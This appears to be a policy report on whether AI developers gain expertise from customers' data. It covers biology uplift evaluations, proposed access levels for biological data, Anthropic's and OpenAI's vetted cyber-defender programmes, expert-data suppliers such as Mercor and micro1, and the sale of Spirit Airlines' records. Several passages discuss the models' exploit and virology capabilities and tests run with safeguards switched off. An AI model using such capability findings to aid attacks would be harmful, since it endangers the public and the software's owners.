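OpenAI also estimated how far specialised training could raise gpt-oss's abilities in biology. It trained an internal version with web browsing on public datasets and its own material, and did not release it. The model improved substantially on many tests, partly because it no longer refused to answer. It beat o3, an older OpenAI model, by one point on one of OpenAI's own tests and trailed it on the others. It roughly matched o3 on outside tests and scored about three to five points above DeepSeek R1, a rival open model that could also browse the web. It still fell short of human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, although OpenAI had prepared data specifically to address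 that weakness.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) concludes that the model did not reach the company's High threshold for biology, the point at which a model could meaningfully help novices create known biological threats. In this case, a well-equipped developer trying to add dangerous biological skill gained less than it would have by switching to a better general model.

### What general models can already do

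General models have since improved greatly. The Virology Capabilities Test contains difficult questions about practical laboratory work with viruses, on which the expert baseline is 21.6%. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives OpenAI's newest flagship a score of about 61%, roughly three points above GPT-6 Astra. The newer model scored about the same on a revised version of the test that is harder to answer using shortcuts. SecureBio, a non-profit, ran the tests with OpenAI's biological filters switched off and excluded questions the model refused, so the score measures the model's knowledge rather than what the public can get from it.

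Astra did slightly better than earlier models on a test about human pathogens, but worse on molecular biology and on highly specialised questions. SecureBio saw no distinct jump in its biological ability. Answering questions is also easier than carrying out an experiment.

There is no public sign that customers' data contributed to these scores, though outsiders cannot rule it out. OpenAI did test GPT-6.2 on 21 experimental results in biology that seven academics had supplied but not yet shared publicly (Turner, 2026, *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*). The model had to estimate how likely each experiment was to support a given hypothesis.

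Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) reported that the proposers were mainly worried about models trained on DNA, not off-the-shelf versions of ChatGPT and Claude. That distinction has become less clear. Tu (2026), in *Claude was trained on protein sequences at scale*, gave 22 language models the beginnings of 668 little-studied microbial proteins and had them predict the next amino acid. Claude Fable 5.2 was right 54% of the time, compared with 9% when the order of the amino acids was shuffled. This gap was larger than for any open protein model in the comparison, including a 10-billion-parameter model trained only on proteins.

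No protein family in the test had more than three papers about it, so Claude could hardly have learned the sequences from scientific writing. Claude also predicted proteins that first became public in August 2026, after its training data ended. Tu tested only proteins from bacteria and similar microbes, so the results do not show whether Anthropic included viral proteins.

OpenAI's and Google's models showed almost no such ability. So although GPT-6.2 Astra is one of the best models at answering virology questions, it shows no sign of having learned from protein sequences on a large scale. It probably learned about laboratory work mostly from text, such as papers and written procedures, which the data levels would barely restrict. The levels are better suited to stopping a model from learning to predict how a change in a virus's sequence would alter its behaviour.

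### How much drug companies' data is hazardous?

Most of the data in the previous cases would fall into BDL-0. A model cannot learn how a virus spreads from Nimbus's measurements of how quickly the body clears a drug, Divergence's antibody designs for allergies, or Enveda's manufacturing files. The same is true of most failed experiments on cancer or heart drugs, however valuable they are.

Customer-contributed data overlaps with hazardous data mainly in infectious disease. A company that wants an antibody to keep working as a virus mutates must measure how well it binds to different variants. Bloomfield and colleagues list antibody binding among their examples of BDL-4 data when the virus belongs to a family that could cause a human pandemic. A model trained on these measurements could learn which variants the antibody would not work against.

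Many gene therapies use AAV, a virus not known to cause disease, to carry genes into patients' cells. Because AAV infects humans, a literal reading of BDL-1 would cover new AAV sequences. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), for a later version of its life-sciences model, lists a test on AAV's outer shell and another on how coronaviruses enter cells among its biological risk evaluations. Work on AAV's shell is routine for gene-therapy companies, which might not expect to see it listed as a biological risk.

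All four controlled levels concern viruses, so the proposal also omits other biological hazards. It would leave unrestricted the toxicity measurements that drug companies routinely make. By contrast, Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reports that Anthropic still barred dual-use work in both virology and toxicology when it cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% in August to reduce false alarms. The size of the cut suggests that a broad rule can block a lot of legitimate biology.

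There seems to be no public estimate of how much of companies' data would fall into each level. The share may be close to zero for a typical company working on cancer, but it could include a large part of a vaccine developer's most valuable records.

### Costs to research and data already public

Even supporters worry about delays. A University of Virginia writer who praised the proposal asked, in *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), how the levels would have worked in the first days of the COVID-19 outbreak. The proposal would lift restrictions on data about any pathogen causing a significant outbreak. But scientists also need data before officials recognise an outbreak, and data on the virus's close relatives might stay restricted even afterwards.

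Ordinary access decisions could be slow too. Bloomfield and colleagues note that NIH committees can take months to decide who may use human genetic data, and that scientists have found some decisions arbitrary and almost impossible to appeal. They propose guaranteed deadlines, clear definitions and an independent appeal. They also want Congress to pay for a secure computing platform, because small laboratories could not afford one.

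Another objection is that hazardous and useful knowledge are hard to separate. The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) notes that the main way to keep a model from learning something hazardous is to exclude large amounts of data, while the most competitive models train on everything available. The *Deep Ignorance* word list shows the difficulty, since closer review cleared nearly half the documents it flagged in the final stage. The proposers answer that their rules should stay narrow and leave the vast majority of biological data open, but whether they would do so depends on definitions the Board has not yet written.

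US policy also favours gathering more biological data for AI. The White House's Genesis Mission aims to train models on massive scientific datasets, and *Treat Biological Data as a Strategic Resource*, by a US biotechnology commission, argues that biological data is important to AI. These aims need not conflict with access controls. *Securing the U.S. Bioeconomy* (Judd, 2026) proposes managed access partly because American biological data is so scattered and incompatible that scientists struggle to use it. Bloomfield and colleagues similarly expect common standards to improve the data available for legitimate training.

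The hardest objection to answer is that so much data is already public and more keeps appearing. In September 2026 the SIB Swiss Institute of Bioinformatics' *Epidemic preparedness boost with new AI-generated knowledge on virus proteins* announced the open release of predicted structures for nearly 7,800 viral proteins, along with models of how proteins interact in 2,800 human-infecting viruses and their relatives. The release was meant to help researchers and drug developers prepare for epidemics. BDL-1 explicitly includes structures predicted by computer from sequences, so the proposed rules would have put at least part of this release behind managed access.

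The proposers argue that controlling new biological data can slow the spread of dangerous abilities, even though they do not try to recall data that is already public. Their reason is that new data is expensive and takes expertise to produce, while computing and code are widely available. Their case is strongest for functional data, which someone has to measure in a laboratory. *Why Data Governance Is the Key to AI Biosecurity*, an interview with two of them, adds that the United States generates most of the data in the higher levels. An American law could therefore cover much of it, although the proposers accept that other countries would eventually need similar rules.

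An alternative is to control the specialised models. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026), from the non-profit security organisation NTI, proposes sorting tools by risk and verifying that their users are legitimate. NTI's Jaime Yassif also supports managed access to data on human pathogens, as one of several layers of defence.

General-purpose AI models may weaken controls on specialised biological tools. The AI Security Institute's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) introduces a test of whether an AI agent can recreate a published tool from limited information. SecureBio reports that a version of GPT-6.2 Astra without biological safeguards scored between 77.9% and 106.6% on the test's tasks, in some cases exceeding the published results. If agents can rebuild a restricted tool this well, its developer gains little by keeping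 the code private. The rebuilt tool still needs training data, so restricting that data could still work, provided nobody has already published it.

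## Cybersecurity: Project Glasswing and access for vetted defenders

In April 2026 Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Within weeks they had used it to find more than ten thousand serious flaws. Anthropic has not published terms specifically about training on this work. It needs customers' data less in cybersecurity than in biology, because a computer can often check whether a software flaw is real. Defenders' records would probably help most with work that is hard to check automatically, such as spotting fraud.

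### Who received Mythos

A *vulnerability* is a flaw that an attacker could use, and an *exploit* is a working way to use it. Defenders try to find vulnerabilities first and repair them with a *patch*. Anthropic started Project Glasswing on 7 April to give defenders a head start before other developers had equally capable models. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists 11 outside launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received Anthropic's model to use on their own code and open-source code.

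Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits, or about $2 million each if divided evenly among the first 50 or so organisations. That is more than 100 times what the customer in the earlier example could save in a year by using its full allowance of free OpenAI tokens. In the announcement, Anthropic did not ask for training data in exchange. Partners would share information and best practices with each other "to the extent they're able", and Anthropic would report publicly within 90 days on what it had learned.

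Computing's *Anthropic softens restrictions on Mythos vulnerability reporting* explains that Anthropic at first required partners to keep their discoveries confidential, which a spokesperson said the partners themselves had requested. Smaller organisations that ran the same software therefore might not hear about its flaws. On 18 May, Reuters' *Anthropic to let partners share Mythos cybersecurity findings with others* (2026) reported that Anthropic now allows partners to inform other companies, government agencies, open-source maintainers and the public, provided they follow responsible disclosure practices. Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman, had argued that "no entity should be contractually restricted from warning others." American Banker's *Anthropic frees Mythos partners to share cyber findings* adds that he urged OpenAI to make the same change to its programme.

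In June Anthropic added around 150 organisations from more than 15 countries, according to RTTNews' *Anthropic boosts Project Glasswing to 150 organizations in 15 countries* (2026). In October it moved Glasswing's members into the highest of three tiers, which Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes:

| Tier | Examples of permitted work | Who can apply | Maximum users |
|---|---|---|---|
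| Defense Access | Responding to incidents, analysing malware, confirming vulnerabilities | Organisations and individuals | No default limit |
| Red Team Access | Authorised simulated attacks, developing exploits | Organisations with specialist testing teams | 75 |
| Specialized Access | Authorised testing of power grids, flight systems and transfers between banks | Organisations, which Anthropic reviews with the US government | 25 |

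### OpenAI's programme

OpenAI opened its programme to more people sooner. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026), published a week after Glasswing began, reports that OpenAI planned to give thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams expanded access once they passed identity checks. OpenAI also introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model that refuses fewer requests from vetted users. Axios described the change as a shift from restricting what models can do to verifying who uses them.

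With the next model, the automatic filters that screen requests refused approved defenders less often, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access for Cyber*. OpenAI still blocked requests that could enable real-world harm. Anthropic moved closer to this approach with its October tiers, under which an independent researcher with a government ID can now apply for Defense Access.

### May the developers train on defenders' work?

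Neither company has published a training rule specific to these programmes. Anthropic shows any additional terms only to applicants, and its public description of the tiers covers data retention for monitoring misuse but does not mention training.

The best guide for business customers is the ordinary rule that Anthropic cannot train on their content unless they opt in. *Behold Mythos!* also reports that Anthropic will use data it retains from Mythos-class models to manage malicious activity, "not to train new models." It is unclear whether the ban on training covers work that partners did on free credits, because an archived version of Anthropic's commercial terms applies it to content "from paid Services".

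Individuals may have less protection. Anthropic offers Defense Access on its Pro and Max plans, where users choose whether to allow training on their chats. *Trusted Access for Cyber* applies OpenAI's ordinary Terms of Use to trusted users, and OpenAI can train on data from personal accounts unless the user opts out. Unless the programmes' private terms override these defaults, a freelance researcher who reports flaws for rewards could contribute more training data than JPMorganChase.

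### What defenders' work could teach a model

Some of the partners' expertise has already reached other customers. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026), a 22 May progress report, announced that qualifying security teams could request the "skills" built by Anthropic and its partners. A skill is a set of instructions for repeated work, which the model reads when it starts a task. Sharing skills makes the model more useful to other defenders without changing its weights.

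Training on defenders' records could go further. Anthropic's own scan of more than 1,000 open-source projects gives an idea of what such records contain. Mythos estimated that it had found 23,019 vulnerabilities, of which 6,202 were of high or critical severity. Six outside security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic, then checked 1,752 of the serious ones:

| Result of the check | Number | Share |
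|---|---|---|
| Real, and as serious as Mythos thought | 1,094 | 62.4% |
| Real, but less serious | 493 | 28.1% |
| False alarm | 165 | 9.4% |

A model could learn from confirmed flaws what dangerous code looks like in a real program, from false alarms what looks dangerous but is not, and from the middle group not to exaggerate. Maintainers also produce patches, which pair faulty code with a corrected version. By 22 May they had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws Anthropic had reported to them.

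The record of an investigation may contain the most expertise. It shows where the investigator looked first, what made them suspicious and when they gave up on a false lead. A finished report leaves most of this out, as a signed contract leaves out the lawyers' discarded drafts.

Anthropic obtained these 1,752 judgements from its own scan of public code, so it did not need a partner's permission to collect them. The company does not say whether it trains on them.

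Partners could still supply many more corrections. Anthropic reports that Cloudflare, which found 2,000 bugs in its own systems, considers Mythos's false-alarm rate better than human testers'. Computing reports that Cloudflare also warned of many false alarms that people had to review, particularly in C and C++ code. Both reports can be true, because even a low rate of false alarms produces many when a model examines so much code.

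### Automatic checking as a substitute

In cybersecurity, software can often do the checking that requires a laboratory in biology. The appendix to *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the AI research organisation Epoch AI, describes how several benchmarks do this. One of them, CyberGym, gives the model descriptions of 1,507 past vulnerabilities, and for each one the model has to make the program crash. The attempt counts only if the repaired version of the program does not crash in the same way, which helps to show that the model found the right flaw.

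Another benchmark, ExploitBench, gives partial credit for up to 16 stages of progress towards a full exploit, as the gene-identification grader did for a correct answer in second place.

A developer can use the same methods for training. Open-source projects publish old versions of their code along with the fixes, so every fixed flaw could become a practice task with a checkable answer. A computer can score the attempts far faster than a laboratory like BigHat's could, and no customer has to provide anything.

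Automatic checks have limits. According to Epoch AI, about 5% of CyberGym's descriptions are too vague to identify the flaw, and a related benchmark needs a second AI model to judge whether the first one used the intended vulnerability. Some flaws do not cause a crash. If a bank's software lets a clerk open a customer's account, an automatic check cannot determine whether that is a mistake unless someone has written down what clerks may see. Expert judgement is still useful for deciding whether such behaviour is a flaw and how severe it is, which depends on what the software is for and who can reach it.

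### How large the jump was

Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in June 2026 and treated finding flaws separately from exploiting them. It combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test exploitation, into a single index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the previous trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

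The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. At 21 notable organisations, recorded serious vulnerabilities were 142% above the 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May. But Glasswing had given defenders up to $100 million to spend on searching, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with that budget. In curl, a widely used and heavily audited open-source tool, Mythos found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that Mythos did better than earlier tools.

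Epoch AI concluded that Mythos's practical advantage in finding flaws was probably that it raised fewer false alarms and judged severity better. This saves defenders a lot of work, because checking and repairing flaws now takes longer than finding them.

### Where Mythos's skill came from

Anthropic attributed Mythos Preview's cyber abilities to its "strong agentic coding and reasoning skills", meaning its ability to plan and carry out long programming tasks. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* says that Anthropic did not train the model on security tasks. The UK's AI Security Institute has seen the same pattern at more than one company. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, the institute increasingly sees cyber skills emerge as a by-product of general improvements in programming and autonomy.

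*Thoughts On Claude Mythos* (2026), a blog post that describes itself as highly speculative, suggests that Anthropic may have trained Mythos specifically in cybersecurity. It points out that Mythos improved much more at cybersecurity than in most other areas. In the blogger's experience, such a spike usually comes from reinforcement learning on that particular skill. Cyberattacks suit this method because checking whether an attack worked is much easier than carrying one out, and there is plenty of free software to practise on. Anthropic had also built test environments for its safety checks, which it could have reused for training.

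A later model provides some evidence on who is right. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes Claude Opus 5, which the company released in July 2026, as "not specifically trained for cyber tasks." On many general tests, Opus 5 was comparable to Mythos 5, the June successor to Mythos Preview. Quartz (2026) reports that Opus 5 found vulnerabilities 79.4% of the time in one of Anthropic's tests, almost the same as Mythos 5's 80%. But it produced working exploits in four challenges, compared with 13 for Mythos 5.

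General programming ability therefore seems to be enough for finding flaws, at least on this test. The gap in exploits suggests that Mythos 5 had something else, which could be targeted training or another difference between the models, such as size. The counts are also small. If two equally capable models shared 17 successes at random, a split at least as uneven as 13 to four would occur about one time in 20. Anthropic may also have learned to hold back this skill in its Opus models. ITPro quotes the company saying that, while training the earlier Opus 4.7, it "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce these capabilities."

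Neither explanation requires customers' data. If the skill came from general programming, Anthropic did not need security records, and if it came from targeted training, Anthropic could have built the tasks from public software. But as with Mythos 5, Anthropic's description of the training data is too general to rule out some contribution from customers.

The partners' findings are especially unlikely to have produced the original jump in capability. Anthropic was using an early version of Mythos Preview internally on 24 February, and partners had used the model for only several weeks when Glasswing began. The April version was much stronger than an early one, but a few weeks of partners' work is unlikely to be the reason. Mythos 5 followed in June, after partners had found thousands of flaws over two months. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 was only modestly better at cybersecurity than Mythos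 Preview.

### What only the partners have

The best argument that customers matter more than this is that outsiders cannot copy some systems. A developer can download the code for a web browser, but not the control software of a particular power grid or the records of how a bank responded to an attack. Glasswing's partners and the members of Anthropic's highest tier work with such systems, so they are among the few organisations that can supply real examples if a model has to learn from them.

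However, Mythos has already found flaws in private code without any known training on it. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, used Mythos and other frontier models on its own products. American Banker reports that on 13 May the company disclosed 26 vulnerabilities at once. It normally discloses fewer than five a month. Private code uses the same programming languages as public code and often has the same kinds of mistakes, so a model can apply much of what it learned from public code to private code.

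Simulations can replace some of the rest. The AI Security Institute has built two imitation networks in which a model has to carry out a whole attack without help. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both. It succeeded in three of ten attempts at Cooling Tower, where every other model had failed each time. But building a realistic imitation requires knowing what a real network looks like, and the people who run real networks know this best.

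Records of past attacks are harder to replace. At one partner bank, Mythos helped stop a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million after a criminal took over a customer's email account and made spoof phone calls. To recognise a fraud like this, a model needs information about how the bank's customers normally behave. Automatic tests can't supply that information, and a bank is unlikely to publish it.

Only one of the benchmarks Epoch AI used was explicitly about defence. It asks models to write rules that detect attacks in a computer system's logs. Benchmarks for attack are easier to build because it is obvious when an attack succeeds, whereas the result of a good defence is mostly that nothing happens. Customers' records could therefore improve a model's defensive skill more than its offensive skill, which would be a reason to encourage some sharing.

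Human expertise also affects how well a model performs in use. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reports that results may depend more on how well people direct the models and check their findings than on fully autonomous hacking. A developer could learn a great deal from watching skilled teams do this. A ban on training does not prevent Anthropic from learning some of this through partners' reports and conversations.

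### The dual-use exchange

A vulnerability report helps the software's owner fix the flaw, but it would also help an attacker who saw it before the fix. Partners can warn each other without letting anyone train a model on the report, and since May they have been free to warn outsiders too. Training a model on these reports creates a longer-lasting risk. The original flaw is of little use to an attacker once everyone has installed a patch, but a model that has learned from thousands of flaws can look for new ones.

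A developer might reduce this risk by training on confirmed flaws and patches but not on exploits. This may partly work, since Opus 5 is nearly as good as Mythos 5 at finding flaws but much worse at exploiting them. Anthropic lets all its users search source code for vulnerabilities with Opus 5 but blocks them from searching compiled programs, which attackers do more often than defenders.

The separation has a drawback for defenders. Epoch AI attributes Mythos's low rate of false alarms partly to its skill with exploits, because a working exploit proves that a flaw is real. When a model lacks that skill, people have to do more of the checking, and they already have too much to check. Several open-source maintainers told Anthropic that they were short of capacity, and some asked it to slow down its reports so that they had time to design patches.

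Defenders' findings can also reach a model without any agreement to share them. In a version of Firefox released on 21 April, Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities it had found with Mythos, and anyone can read Firefox's code. Opus 5's knowledge extends to May 2026, so its training data may include some of those repairs. Flaws in private software are less likely to reach a model this way, because a company can announce a repair without publishing the code.

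## Hired experts and purchased company records

A developer that cannot train on its customers' data can hire people who do the same work as those customers, or buy records from companies willing to sell them. In the first half of 2026, makers of general AI models paid one supplier of experts, Mercor, about $560 million. Experts can use their skill and judgement to create training tasks, and they sometimes pass on knowledge that their employers never agreed to share. They cannot reproduce years of company records from memory, so developers and their suppliers have begun to buy such records.

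### What the experts produce

Mercor, micro1, Surge AI and Handshake AI recruit specialists and sell their work to developers. Mercor's customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese account of reporting by The Information. Mercor's contractors include lawyers, doctors and researchers with PhDs. Sacra's *micro1* lists physicists and senior software engineers among the experts micro1 supplies.

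For reinforcement learning, an expert usually writes a task, a reference answer and a list of grading criteria, called a *rubric*, much as Harvey's lawyers do. A lawyer might invent a supply contract with no limit on liability, write the advice a good associate would give, and award points for noticing the gap, explaining its consequences and leaving harmless clauses alone. A biologist could do the same with an experiment that lacks a control. A security specialist can often replace the rubric with an automatic check.

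OpenAI and Handshake organise this work through a project called Stagecraft. Shopifreaks' *OpenAI Is Paying Freelancers $50-$500/Hour to Train ChatGPT on Niche Professions* (2026) reports that the project employs 3,000 to 4,000 freelancers from hundreds of occupations, including soil science and commercial flying. Each freelancer invents a person with a job to do, defines what that person has to deliver, and writes realistic prompts. Handshake reviews every submission twice, and OpenAI reviews it again before using it for training. According to AITraining.jobs' *Independent Consultant/Entrepreneur, Sales, Marketing & Business Strategy (Domain Expert) at micro1*, micro1 offers business consultants a narrower range of pay, $40 to $120 an hour, to judge AI-written sales proposals and marketing campaigns.

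Some suppliers also build *environments*, simulated workplaces where a model can practise. Mercor bought one such company, Deeptune, in 2026. In *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, Mercor's chief executive says that Deeptune's team had spent two years recreating hundreds of business applications (Foody, 2026). Halluminate, which has nine employees, sells finance environments to four leading US developers. The company said its annualised revenue was in the mid-eight figures, or tens of millions of dollars, according to *Nine-Person Halluminate Raises $30 Million* (Shao, 2026).

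Mercor is much larger. Weinberg and Hornstein report in *Mercor's Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* that its gross revenue was $614 million in the first half of 2026, about 91% of it from makers of general models. Mercor passes about two-thirds of its gross revenue on to its experts. Sacra estimates that by the end of October gross revenue had reached an annual rate of $3 billion at Mercor and $1 billion at micro1. In November Mercor raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion.

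This spending is indirect evidence that expert-written material improves general models. OpenAI let its discount for customers' datasets lapse, but it and its competitors keep buying more from Mercor. They could be overestimating the benefit, and some of the money pays for tests instead of training data. But they can measure the effect of what they buy, and they probably would not have increased their spending this fast if they had found no benefit.

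### What 1,000 tasks cost

The hourly rates allow a rough comparison between the cost of buying expert work and of rewarding a customer for sharing it. The table below uses assumed times for each task, including the model answer, the rubric and the reviews. It also assumes that the supplier charges $1.50 for every dollar it pays an expert, based on the two-thirds share that Mercor's experts receive.

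| Type of task | Hours per task | Pay per hour | Experts' pay for 1,000 tasks | Price to the developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short and routine | 3 | $50 | $150,000 | $225,000 |
| Professional | 6 | $100 | $600,000 | $900,000 |
| Long, by senior specialists | 10 | $300 | $3,000,000 | $4,500,000 |

Now suppose that a customer had shared 1,000 similar tasks with OpenAI in return for the old discount on a fine-tuned o4-mini, which saved $2 per million input tokens and $8 per million output tokens. A customer that used a billion tokens a month, four-fifths of them input, would have saved:

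(9,600 × $2) + (2,400 × $8) = $38,400 a year

At that rate, it would have taken more than 23 years to save the $900,000 OpenAI would pay for the professional tasks. The free tokens OpenAI gives for sharing ordinary traffic are worth even less, at most about $18,000 a year under the earlier assumptions.

The deal was slightly less bad for the customer than this suggests, because the company would have built the dataset for its own model anyway. The $38,400 was extra money, to be weighed against the risk of helping competitors.

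### Expertise that belongs to an employer

In January 2026 Wired reported that OpenAI and Handshake were asking contractors to upload real work from past and current jobs. The requested files included code and presentations, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Asks Contractors to Upload Real-World Work to Train Next-Gen AI Agents*. Contractors had to supply the original request along with the finished work. The two are more useful together than separately because they show both the task a manager set and the work delivered in response. *Inside OpenAI’s New Experiment* (Abdullahi, 2026) describes the purpose as testing OpenAI's systems on real jobs, while Outlook Business also mentions training.

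OpenAI gave the contractors a tool called "Superstar Scrubbing" to help them remove private and proprietary information. This leaves the contractors to decide much of what is confidential, although they are being paid for the upload and may not know what a former employer considers secret. An intellectual property lawyer quoted in *OpenAI is reportedly asking contractors to upload real work from past jobs* (2026) said OpenAI was "putting itself at great risk".

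Mercor has a stricter rule. According to *How AI labs use Mercor to get the data companies won’t share*, Foody said the company tells contractors not to upload documents from their former workplaces, but acknowledged that "there are things that happen". Most of the contractors had worked at law firms, investment banks and other secretive businesses, and some still had their day jobs.

An employer's expertise can reach a developer even if everyone follows that rule. Employment law generally lets people take their skills to a new job but not their old employer's secrets, and the line between the two is hard to draw. A former associate who writes a fictional merger agreement will naturally base it on mergers she has worked on. She may also reproduce the contract review checklist that her firm spent years refining, without copying any document. The firm's own contract with OpenAI does not prevent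 this, because it covers only what the firm sends through its account. Even if the firm has turned off all data sharing, it may never find out that a former associate has taught its methods to OpenAI's model.

Removing names from company records does little to stop a model from learning what the company knows. *Customer data for AI use* (Brown, 2026), a technology lawyer's analysis, calls this problem a "knowledge leak". It describes a hypothetical manufacturer whose records link a certain combination of vibration, temperature and maintenance history to a breakdown three weeks later. A competitor would gain a great deal from a model that has learned this pattern, even though knowing which machine failed and when would be useless to it.

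This also matters for companies that hire Mercor to test their own AI agents. Foody writes that Mercor uses the same experts and methods for companies and AI developers, and that "What we learn on one side makes us better on the other." He does not say that Mercor passes companies' data to developers, but lessons about what the companies' employees do and where models fail could still pass between the two sides, much as they do when a developer's own engineers work with a customer.

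Hackers also target suppliers. Mercor suffered a security breach in March 2026 (Lazarus, 2026, *AI unicorn Mercor acquires Deeptune after founder Brendan Foody backed the startup*). Meta then suspended its work with Mercor and had not resumed it by July, according to 茄子.

### What hired experts cannot supply

Experts can write down only what they know. A chemist who has left a drug company may remember that a certain family of molecules tended to be toxic, and could write a good task about it, but she cannot reproduce from memory 55,000 measurements like those Amazon used to train Nimbus's model.

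Long records of real decisions are similarly hard to replace. Perhaps no single employee of Brown's manufacturer knows the pattern that predicts a breakdown, because it is visible only across thousands of cases. Invented tasks also tend to be tidier than real work, where a decision may depend on an email from last year, an exception missing from the manual and a colleague on holiday. Foody himself distinguishes between knowing how to do a task and knowing how a specific company does it, and writes that neither kind of knowledge is inherent in any model.

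### micro1's $1 billion for company data

On 9 October 2026 micro1 announced that it would spend $1 billion over the next 12 months on buying and licensing companies' operational data. *micro1 commits $1bn to company data for AI agents, financed by Citi* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Citi and Hercules Capital, which lends to startups, are providing the money. micro1 could hardly have paid for this out of its own income, because the $1 billion equals Sacra's estimate of its annual revenue, much of which presumably goes to its experts.

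micro1 wants operating procedures, internal documents, project histories, customer records and evidence of how teams make decisions. micro1's *Monetize your company's operational data* gives examples from each department, such as bug tracking from software teams and contract reviews from legal teams. It also asks for employees' feedback on AI answers, which can serve as ready-made grades. Laboratory results do not appear among the examples, so the fund may do little to fill the gap in biology.

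The company advertises three levels of payment:

- more than $100,000 for a qualified partnership
- more than $500,000 for a large dataset or continuing work with several teams
- more than $1 million for "highly unique" data that would be especially valuable to frontier developers

The money would cover 10,000 companies at $100,000 each, or 1,000 at $1 million each. micro1 is looking for fairly small businesses, and its *Enterprise Data Partnership* specifies 30 to 200 employees. For a company of that size, $500,000 may be welcome extra income, but a large drug company or law firm would earn too little from the deal to justify the risk.

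micro1 turns the data into environments for training AI agents. It promises to limit who can see the originals, keep each company's data separate, let sellers review samples and delete the data when the agreement requires it. It removes personal information "when relevant" and may have some records rewritten so that they keep the structure of the work but are harder to trace. Sellers keep ownership of their data. These promises deal mainly with exposure of the records. They do not stop a model from learning how the business works, since that is what micro1's customers are paying for.

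micro1's full customer list is not public. The company describes its market as AI research companies and businesses. *Little-known AI startup Micro1 tries to trump Google's bid* (Shao, 2026) reports that micro1 promised in a September court filing to pass data only to "named AI-laboratory customers" but did not name them. micro1 also said it had completed more than 50 data deals in 45 days, without naming the sellers or disclosing the prices. A developer that buys a finished environment may not know whose records went into it, which would make the source of a model's skill very hard to trace.

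### Google's purchase of Spirit Airlines' records

micro1 made that filing because it wanted to buy the records of Spirit Airlines, a US carrier that stopped flying in May 2026. Google had won a bankruptcy auction for them in August with a bid of $10 million, ahead of Mercor's $7.5 million. micro1 then offered $12.5 million and additional privacy promises.

The archive contained an estimated 100 million emails and half a billion Microsoft Teams messages, according to Smalley's *Judge signs off on sale of Spirit Airlines’ data to Google* (2026). George Washington University's *Google Buys Spirit Airlines Data to Boost AI Capabilities* (2026) reports that it also contained about 30 million lines of code. Google's price therefore came to less than two cents per message, including the code. A professional task in the earlier example costs $900, but it comes with a rubric. Spirit went bankrupt,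 so Google would not want a model to imitate all of the airline's decisions and will have to work out which ones were good.

The sale never included the profiles of Spirit's 97.5 million passengers. A Google spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the company would "not receive any personal information", because a third party would de-identify the records first. The flight attendants' union objected anyway, and 121 federal lawmakers criticised the deal. Google then agreed to stricter terms:

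- The sale excludes employees' medical data, drug and alcohol tests, identity documents, and safety and disciplinary records.
- An independent assessor, chosen in collaboration with the union, reviews the de-identified data.
- Google keeps the data confidential and does not try to identify anyone in it.

Judge Sean Lane approved the $10 million sale on 17 November. EconoTimes' *Google Wins $10 Million Bid for Spirit Airlines Data* (2026) reported the next day that the court had not yet entered the written order and that nobody had confirmed the transfer. The court's privacy ombudsman had recommended approval after considering the risks to passengers, but her review did not cover employees.

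How much Google can learn from the archive depends on what remains after this process. Airways' *Judge Approves Google's US$10 Million Purchase of Spirit Airlines Data* explains that the de-identification is meant to preserve the links between records. If a message about a faulty part is still linked to the maintenance task and the delayed flight, a model could learn how a team handled the problem from beginning to end. Experts quoted in Law360's *Spirit's Ch. 11 Sale Offers AI New Data, With Privacy Concerns* said that removing too much personal information could make the data much less useful. The excluded safety records were probably among the most instructive, since they describe what went wrong.

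Bankruptcy also changes who decides whether to share a company's records, and raising money for creditors takes priority over concerns about competitors and the company's future. Jonathan Siddharth, chief executive of the data firm Turing, told The Information that Turing had bought the code of five to ten failed startups for an average price in the tens of thousands of dollars. A failed biotech company could sell its unpublished experiments in the same way, if patients' consent and its contracts with partners allowed it.

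## The 2026 dispute over retaining customers' prompts

In June 2026 Anthropic began requiring business customers who used its newest models to let it keep their prompts and the models' answers for 30 days. Customers with zero data retention (ZDR), whose prompts Anthropic had discarded at once, had to give up that protection to use Claude Fable 5. Anthropic wanted the records to detect misuse, but some companies feared that it would use them to learn their business. Anthropic and OpenAI have since designed systems that monitor prompts without letting the developer's staff read them. As with law firms' files, there is no public evidence that either company trained a general model on business customers' prompts without permission. However, a customer who discovered such training would have few good legal remedies.

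### The 30-day rule

The rule took effect on 9 June, when Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* describes it as overriding earlier zero-retention agreements. Customers could keep zero retention for older models and set up a separate workspace with retention switched on for Fable 5. Consumers and most businesses noticed no change, because Anthropic already stored their conversations.

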